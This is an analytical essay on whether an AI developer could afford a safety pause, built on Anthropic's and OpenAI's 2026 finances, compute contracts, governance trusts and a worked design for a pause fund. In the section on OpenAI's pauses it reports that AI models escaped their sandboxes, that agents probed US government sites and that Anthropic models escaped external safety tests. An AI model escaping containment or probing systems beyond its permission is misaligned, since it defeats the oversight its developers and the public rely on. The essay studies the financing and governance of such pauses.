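In the three months to September 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0bn, operating costs of $17.5bn and an operating loss of $567m, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $68bn and its operating costs about $70bn.

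Some of those costs use no cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that they included $2.0bn of charges for a programme that matches donations. Anthropic also pays its staff partly in shares. Excluding these two items, it made an operating profit of 15% of revenue, or about $2.5bn. That implies other costs of $14.4bn in the quarter, or about $58bn a year. This figure is a better guide to cash outflow, though it ignores the timing of payments and any equipment Anthropic buys.

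The net loss of $23.3bn for the quarter is a much worse guide, because it came mostly from a rise in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. The same effect produced a loss of about $80bn in the first half of the year, when, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9bn.

Computing power, or "compute", is the largest cost. Anthropic spent $9.9bn on it in the third quarter, 77% more than in the second, according to the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*. Most of it probably goes on research. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) put compute at 55% of revenue in the first half of the year, or about $9bn. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that serving customers cost $2.4bn in those six months. Even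 if all of that was compute, nearly three-quarters of the compute spending went on something else. Kahn's figure for research compute, $9.7bn, is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.

A halt to training would therefore free most of Anthropic's computing power, but it would save money only where Anthropic could stop paying. The easiest part to give up is what it rents under short-term commitments, which cost $5.0bn in the third quarter. Ending these rentals would cut costs by $20bn a year, and the remaining compute would still cost about four times what Anthropic spent serving customers in an average quarter of the first half. Halting training might thus make the company profitable for a while.

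A pause would then start to hurt sales. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn noted that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8bn of future purchases, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had already taken about $600m off revenue growth between the second and third quarters. A developer with nothing new to sell would probably have to offer more discounts.

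### The gap after one year

Suppose Anthropic's annualised revenue fell steadily from $68bn to $34bn over a year. It would take in about $51bn, and if costs stayed at $70bn, the gap would be $19bn. This is slightly less than the $20bn a year that Anthropic spends on short-term compute, so halting training could in principle save enough to cover the gap for the first year, if Anthropic could end those commitments immediately. If it kept training and only withheld releases, it would still need the compute and would have to find the $19bn elsewhere.

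Costs would rise, though, because Anthropic has contracts for much more compute. Its amended prospectus of 10 November listed $70.7bn of purchase and lease payments due in the twelve months after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for compute, which would cost only $39bn a year at the third-quarter rate. Replacing the $39bn with the $70.7bn raises the estimate of yearly cash costs from $58bn to $89bn. This is rough, since some of the payments may be for equipment or deposits.

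| Gap over one year, $bn | All costs at third-quarter rate | Without non-cash costs | With the coming year's contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales stay level | 2 | surplus of 10 | 21 |
| Sales fall steadily by half | 19 | 7 | 38 |
| No sales | 70 | 58 | 89 |

Anthropic would be an estimated $21bn short (last column) even if it kept every customer and its sales only stopped growing. It told investors in the prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

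Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the worst tenth of the outcomes it expects. That gives it some protection against a disappointing year, but a pause that halved sales would be much worse than slow growth, and Anthropic would be choosing it after signing the purchase contracts.

### Which contracts Anthropic could leave

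Anthropic's commitments came to $895.4bn in the filing of 2 November and $900.9bn eight days later. About $452bn is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, payments up to 2030 average about $117bn a year, far more than Anthropic's current revenue. The total excludes a further $150bn to $175bn of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

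Anthropic might not owe all of the $900bn if it paused. It or a supplier may be able to end some of the contracts, and others take effect only if certain conditions are met, such as the supplier obtaining financing, buildings or regulatory approval. Cape Fear Advisors found that these contracts account for $213.8bn of the total. Only $4.3bn of that is due by September 2027, so escaping these contracts would hardly help in the first year. If the rest was due by 2030 and Anthropic escaped all of it, its average payments after the first year would fall from $117bn to about $53bn a year. It is unlikely to escape so much, because a supplier that obtains its financing can hold Anthropic to the deal.

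Other contracts are much firmer. Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2bn whether or not it uses the capacity. It pays only as they deliver the capacity, so a late data centre would delay payment.

Anthropic's most flexible large contracts are two with SpaceX, which will together cost about $3.1bn a month once SpaceX delivers everything. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice after initial periods that finish in January and March 2027. If Anthropic halted training in December 2026, it would still pay for one until about April and the other until the end of May. After that it could save up to $37bn a year. The $70.7bn of payments due in the coming year may already exclude the months after Anthropic could cancel, so subtracting the saving from the table's last column could count it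 twice.

Anthropic said its short-term compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts, and its total compute costs rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. But a developer that seriously expected to pause might think the flexibility worth paying for. The Scott Trust accepts a similar cost when it keeps some of its money in bonds and cash.

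A developer might also resell the compute it no longer needed, if its contracts allowed this. That would work best if it paused alone while others were short of capacity. If several large developers paused together, they would all try to sell at once, and the price would probably collapse.

### How large the reserve would have to be

For a pause of known length, the developer needs enough to cover each year's gap, including the time its sales take to recover afterwards. If Gₜ is the gap in year t, the reserve is

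E = G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ

A two-year pause at third-quarter costs would leave the company with a total gap of about $75bn. This assumes that sales fall by half during the first year, stay at that level for the second, and take a third year to recover. The gap would be $19bn in the first year, $36bn in the second and $19bn in the third. Investing the reserve at a real return of 3% would reduce the sum needed by only about $4bn, because the company would spend the money so soon.

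If the sales never came back, the developer would need a permanent endowment equal to the yearly gap divided by the real return. At a 3% return, covering a gap of $36bn a year would take $1.2tn, and covering all of Anthropic's costs with no sales would take $2.3tn. Investors briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2tn on its first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In practice, a company that had permanently lost half its sales would shrink rather than seek an endowment of that size.

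The $75bn is less than Anthropic already has. At the end of September it had $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available credit, Nolan reported, though lenders might restrict the credit if it paused. The November share sale raised another $81.3bn, but some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, who were also selling. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) said the company would receive nothing from their sales.

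Including future contracts changes the estimate considerably. With the coming year's payments followed by the $117bn average, the same two-year pause and recovery would need about $224bn, roughly all of the September money and the share sale combined. With the lower average of $53bn, it would need about $95bn. The higher figure is probably too high for a pause starting now, since payments are likely to rise over the period and the early years would cost less than the average. The range is wide mainly because of the contracts, so a developer planning for a pause could reduce the reserve by tens of billions of dollars by negotiating better cancellation terms.

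A pause that lasts until some safety problem is solved is harder to plan for, because nobody knows how long that will take. In this example, each extra year at half the usual sales costs another $36bn, before any growth in compute payments.

### The Guardian's fund by comparison

The Guardian's endowment is about 4.8 times its yearly revenue. An endowment with the same ratio to Anthropic's revenue would be about $325bn. The Guardian's endowment, worth about $1.8bn, would cover Anthropic's costs for nine days.

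These comparisons, which make Anthropic look almost unprotected, measure a fund against a company's size and ignore how much income it might lose. A more useful measure is how long each could carry on with no revenue. The Guardian spent about £300m in 2024/25, so its fund could have paid for everything for about four years. Anthropic's September money would last about two years at third-quarter costs, or somewhat under a year and a half if it also had to make all the contracted compute payments.

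The Guardian is very unlikely to lose all its revenue, because its readers and advertisers would all have to leave at once. A developer that withdrew its models would lose nearly all its revenue that day. Most of the Guardian's large costs are wages, which it can cut within months through redundancies, as it did after 2016. Anthropic's main cost is compute, and some of its contracts last until 2045.

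### OpenAI's two short pauses

OpenAI halted frontier training twice in 2026 and kept selling its existing models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026) described a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dated this pause to July, so it may have begun before OpenAI announced it.

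The second pause followed another escape, on 20 September. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models carried on as normal. OpenAI later gave the dates of the pause as 20 September to 1 October in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

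The clearest cost was the training run in which the escape happened. OpenAI decided to abandon it and start a new one with more safeguards, so it lost at least some of the compute it had already used. Its computers also stood idle unless it found other work for them. At the third-quarter rate, eleven days of the compute Anthropic doesn't need for customers would be worth nearly $900m. OpenAI's figure may have been quite different. A developer would have to pay for most of this compute anyway, so the main loss would be delayed research.

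Anthropic took smaller steps over the summer, after its models had escaped from external safety tests. 北京商报 reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. Anthropic still paid the engineers, but they were no longer building things to sell, another cost that would be hard to find in the accounts.

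These estimates depend most on the assumption about how quickly customers leave a developer that has stopped improving its models, and OpenAI's pauses were too short to test it. Few businesses would change supplier over eleven days. But OpenAI set no end date when it announced the September pause. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. Five eleven-day pauses in a year would take 55 days out of training, a delay that customers might begin to notice.

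## Whether an endowment would make an AI developer's pause credible

The argument for giving an AI developer an endowment runs roughly like this:

1. People doubt a promise to pause because a long pause could ruin the company that made it.
2. A reserve that replaced the lost income would remove that danger.
3. People would then have good reason to believe the promise.

The Guardian's dispute with HSBC fits this pattern, since the newspaper could lose a large advertiser without risking its survival. But the Guardian also wanted to publish the story. A developer with enough money to pause may still prefer to keep developing AI.

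### What developers have promised

In 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. It committed the company to stopping development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

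Under the version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), most of the promises depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can show strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
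| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anything else | To "strongly consider" a pause |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that helps double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic's promise in the first row lapses when "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A reserve would not change that, because the condition concerns Anthropic's rivals, not its finances. Anthropic says that if one developer paused and others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's board can also rewrite the policy after consulting the company's trust. Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December 2026.

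OpenAI's charter requires its directors, in decisions on safety and security, to consider only the company's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. It also lets a safety committee veto what the company does. These rules let people order a pause but don't specify when they must. For its September pause, OpenAI also left itself to judge when it had enough safeguards to resume.

In November Anthropic delayed a model without an endowment to pay for the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Dario Amodei had put off training the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He called the decision a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the delay could last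 longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic had just raised a lot of money by selling shares, so this is only evidence that a rich developer can afford a short delay out of its ordinary funds.

The essay that announced the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), gave less support to a long one. In it, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thought AI would bring great benefits and that developers could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe AI could be built safely.

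None of these reasons is a lack of money. Money may still be a factor, since companies seldom admit to putting revenue before safety, and Anthropic needs rapid growth to meet its commitments. But if Amodei means what he wrote, an endowment would not persuade him to pause for long.

Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that the offer was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. Anthropic's promise is easy to believe because keeping it would slow the company so little. Even over six generations of models, the waits would total at most 84 days, and Anthropic could use its older models for research in the meantime.

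### Being able to pause and wanting to

Let C be the cash that a pause costs a developer, and L the value it puts on the lead it would lose. Let H be the value it puts on avoiding the harm, and F the money it gets only if it pauses when it should. The developer is better off pausing if

F + H > C + L

A company that expects a pause to cost it $10bn in cash and $20bn in competitive position, and values the avoided harm at $5bn, would need F to be more than $25bn.

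Ordinary savings are not part of F, because the company keeps them whether it pauses or not. In September, Anthropic had enough cash and credit to fund a two-year pause, according to an estimate based on third-quarter costs. That made a pause possible but gave Anthropic no extra reason to choose one, and the same money could pay for more computing power. To change the developer's incentives, someone has to lock the money away and release it only for a pause.

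Even a locked fund could encourage racing. A developer that knows the fund will cover a bad year may keep less cash of its own or sign larger computing contracts, much as GMG spent more freely after the Auto Trader sale. Either would raise C, and the fund would no longer be large enough.

The lost lead is harder to deal with. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, expect other companies to rush into any profitable work that a more cautious company gives up, and add that engineers could take an abandoned project to another company or start their own. A developer with cash left after the pause could regain some of its lead by renting more computing power and hiring more researchers. This would work less well if its rivals had spent the pause building models that speed up their own research, because their advantage would keep growing.

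If developers paused together, none of them would lose ground to the others, and their sales would fall less because customers leave mainly when a rival's models improve. They would therefore need smaller reserves than a developer that paused alone, which would lose its lead even with a large reserve.

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress across the industry. Under his plan, democratic governments and companies would govern the pace together while the United States seeks an understanding with China. Governments would probably have to take part anyway, since competitors who privately agree to stop developing products may break competition law. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

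### Investors, staff and suppliers

The Scott Trust has no outside shareholders to satisfy, but Anthropic and OpenAI raised their money from investors who expect a return. Putting money into a pause fund would leave the companies less to spend on growth or pay out to investors, and the pause itself would cut profits.

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter studied "mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a company's social purpose and who answer only to themselves. They found only three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had combined such guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflicted with the mission. Critics usually worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure, but Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much and harm both the investors and their own cause.

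Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed that an independent board would protect the company's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that the company's Israeli licensee would lose its licence. After boycotts, lawsuits and a fall of billions of dollars in its market value, Unilever went against the board's wishes and let the licensee sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

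OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, apparently in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

Two failures are a small sample, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains the OpenAI episode differently. It argues that the board had too little power because employees and Microsoft were "superstakeholders". They stood to profit from OpenAI's growth, as shareholders do, but could also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computers.

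The two explanations are compatible. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but no practical way to run OpenAI without the people who objected. A pause fund would have helped the board only a little. It could have paid salaries and computing bills, which would have reassured employees and suppliers who wanted nothing else, but not those who also wanted to protect the value of their shares. Anthropic has the same difficulty with Google and Amazon, which are investors in the company and two of its largest suppliers.

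Investors in Anthropic also have a more direct power. Fried and Reiter described the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust as it stood in May 2026, before the public share sale. The trust appointed four of the seven directors. Some decisions could require the votes of 61% of the directors, meaning five of the seven, or the consent of a particular director whom investors had chosen. A supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, and so presumably remove the trustees and the directors they had appointed. Anthropic had not disclosed how large that supermajority had to be.

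Fried calls this power a kill switch and thinks it makes the arrangement workable. He told Gioino that if investors really disliked a plan, he would expect the guardians to "back off". A pause is an obvious example of a plan investors might dislike. But Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would remove the guardians while humanity was truly at risk, partly because the public or the government might react badly. They think investors are most likely to act when the guardians seem unreasonable. A pause meant to prevent a disaster will often look unreasonable, because the disaster hasn't happened. Agreeing in advance on what should cause a pause would help, because investors would then know about the risk of a pause when they buy their shares.

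A company without outside investors avoids this conflict. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the equity and a separate trust has 93% of the votes. The Guardian has no outside investors either. An AI developer could reach the same position only if its investors sold or gave up their shares. John Scott gave away shares worth about £1m in 1936, but nobody is likely to do the same with a company that investors have valued at more than $2tn.

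### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has both power and wealth, whereas Anthropic's trust has only power. The details for the two AI companies are from May 2026:

| Body | Power over the company | Wealth | Power of outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Trust | Appoints the editor and approves GMG's budget | £1.35bn in varied investments | None, because there are no outside investors |
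| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can veto actions on safety grounds | 26% of OpenAI | Two-thirds of the other shares can remove a third of the directors within a year |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appoints four of seven directors | No financial stake | A supermajority can end the trust |

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI looks like the Scott Trust's position before 2007, when the Trust relied on Trader Media. But unlike Trader Media, OpenAI is the company that would have to pause, so a pause could shrink the Foundation's wealth just when OpenAI needed it.

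If OpenAI were worth $1tn, the stake would be worth $260bn. Raising $36bn, the earlier estimate of Anthropic's shortfall over a year with half its usual sales, would mean selling 14% of the stake. If the pause had already halved the share price, it would mean selling 28%, and such a large sale would probably push the price down further.

The only direct evidence on how investors react points the other way. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the six-week delay. Investors may have thought that a safer model was worth more than six weeks. But rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread that weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise. One morning's trading after a short delay is also a poor guide to a pause that might last for years. If developers paused because of a danger in the technology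 itself, shares in other AI companies and chipmakers could fall too, so buying a wider range of AI shares would not solve the problem.

The stake may also affect the directors' motives. Fried and Reiter point out that OpenAI's directors also sit on the Foundation's board, where they can direct its money to causes they favour. They can give away more when OpenAI earns more.

The Foundation could reduce both problems by selling some shares gradually and buying government bonds, much as GMG turned its stake in Auto Trader into an investment fund. It would risk the same regret if the shares later soared. It would also have to convince the state officials who supervise it that supporting a company with private investors was a proper use of a nonprofit's money. A loan might be easier to justify than a gift.

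### Proposals close to a pause fund

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers two kinds of debt that scholars have designed for companies with social aims. A company that issues a "corporate social responsibility bond" doesn't have to repay the lender if it meets an agreed social goal. "Flexible low yield paper" is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company.

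A developer could adapt both loans, though neither is a pause reserve. With one, the lender could cancel part of the debt if the developer paused when it had agreed to, which would increase F. The other would make refusing to pause expensive. The chapter's own objection is that too few investors would accept such terms, a serious problem when a developer needs billions of dollars. It recommends that citizens who see AI as a serious threat not rely on private arrangements to deal with it.

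*AI Governance*, by the investment fund Variant, is about the power to stop a release rather than the money to pay for stopping it. A board that only has to listen to a safety body can ignore its advice, so Variant recommends giving that body the right to block a release once a model crosses a defined risk threshold. The wording should let a court determine whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the company went ahead anyway.

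### A six-month pause worked through

A simple fund for one developer could combine these ideas. Suppose the developer has revenue of $68bn a year, like Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. If it stopped training for six months, its sales would fall at a rate that would halve them in a year. They would be down by a quarter at the end of the pause and take another six months to recover. The developer would lose $4.25bn of sales during the pause and the same again during the recovery, or $8.5bn in all. A $10bn fund would cover this with a small margin.

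The developer pays in $5bn at the start and then 5% of its revenue, or $3.4bn a year, so the fund is full after about a year and a half. If nothing triggers a pause within ten years, the money goes back to the developer. This refund makes the scheme easier to justify to investors than a permanent gift.

A separate trust holds the money in cash and short-term government bonds. Its five trustees cannot work for the developer or own shares in any AI company. The developer appoints one of them and cannot remove the others. Lawyers would have to make sure that creditors could not claim the fund if the developer went bankrupt.

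The contract names a trigger, such as a model under test reaching a computer outside its sandbox without permission. An outside evaluator with access to the developer's records decides whether this has happened. If it has, the developer must stop training more capable models until the evaluator confirms that it has fixed the fault, which in this example takes six months. The trustees pay each month according to a schedule agreed in advance, but never more than the actual fall in sales, so that a developer does not profit from a pause.

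| Months after the trigger | Sales lost, $bn | Left in the fund, $bn |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| 4–6 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 7–9 (training resumes) | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10–12 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Half of the loss comes after the pause ends, so a fund that paid only while training was stopped would leave that half uncovered.

Neither the developer's managers nor its board can block the evaluator's decision. They can appeal to an arbitrator, but training stays paused during the appeal. The trustees can withhold payments if the evaluator finds that training has continued. Shareholders could replace the directors who signed the contract, but the contract would still bind the new directors. The developer could still break the contract and train anyway, but it would then lose whatever is in the fund, and the trustees would give the money to a charity.

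The fund would remove the cash problem almost completely but do much less to make up for losing the lead. A developer that paused would keep its claim on the full $10bn but lose $8.5bn in sales, leaving it only $1.5bn ahead. Suppose the company is worth $2tn and its directors believe that falling six months behind would reduce that value by 1%, or $20bn, on top of the lost sales. They would then give up the fund rather than pause, unless they put a high value on avoiding the harm. The fund would need to hold more than $28.5bn to make pausing worthwhile on financial grounds alone.

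So a $10bn fund would mainly help directors who already wanted to pause but feared the financial damage to the company. They could tell investors that the money was available and that the company would forfeit it by refusing to pause. The contract would also be harder to rewrite than Anthropic's policy. But it could cover only dangers that the two sides had described in advance, so an unfamiliar one might not meet the definition.

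Several developers could sign the same contract, under which a trigger at any one of them would stop them all. They would then lose ground only to companies outside the scheme, so a much smaller fund might be enough. Each developer would also have a strong reason to care about safety at the others, since a rival's careless test could halt its own training for six months. For the same reason, they would all want the evaluator to conclude that nothing serious had happened.
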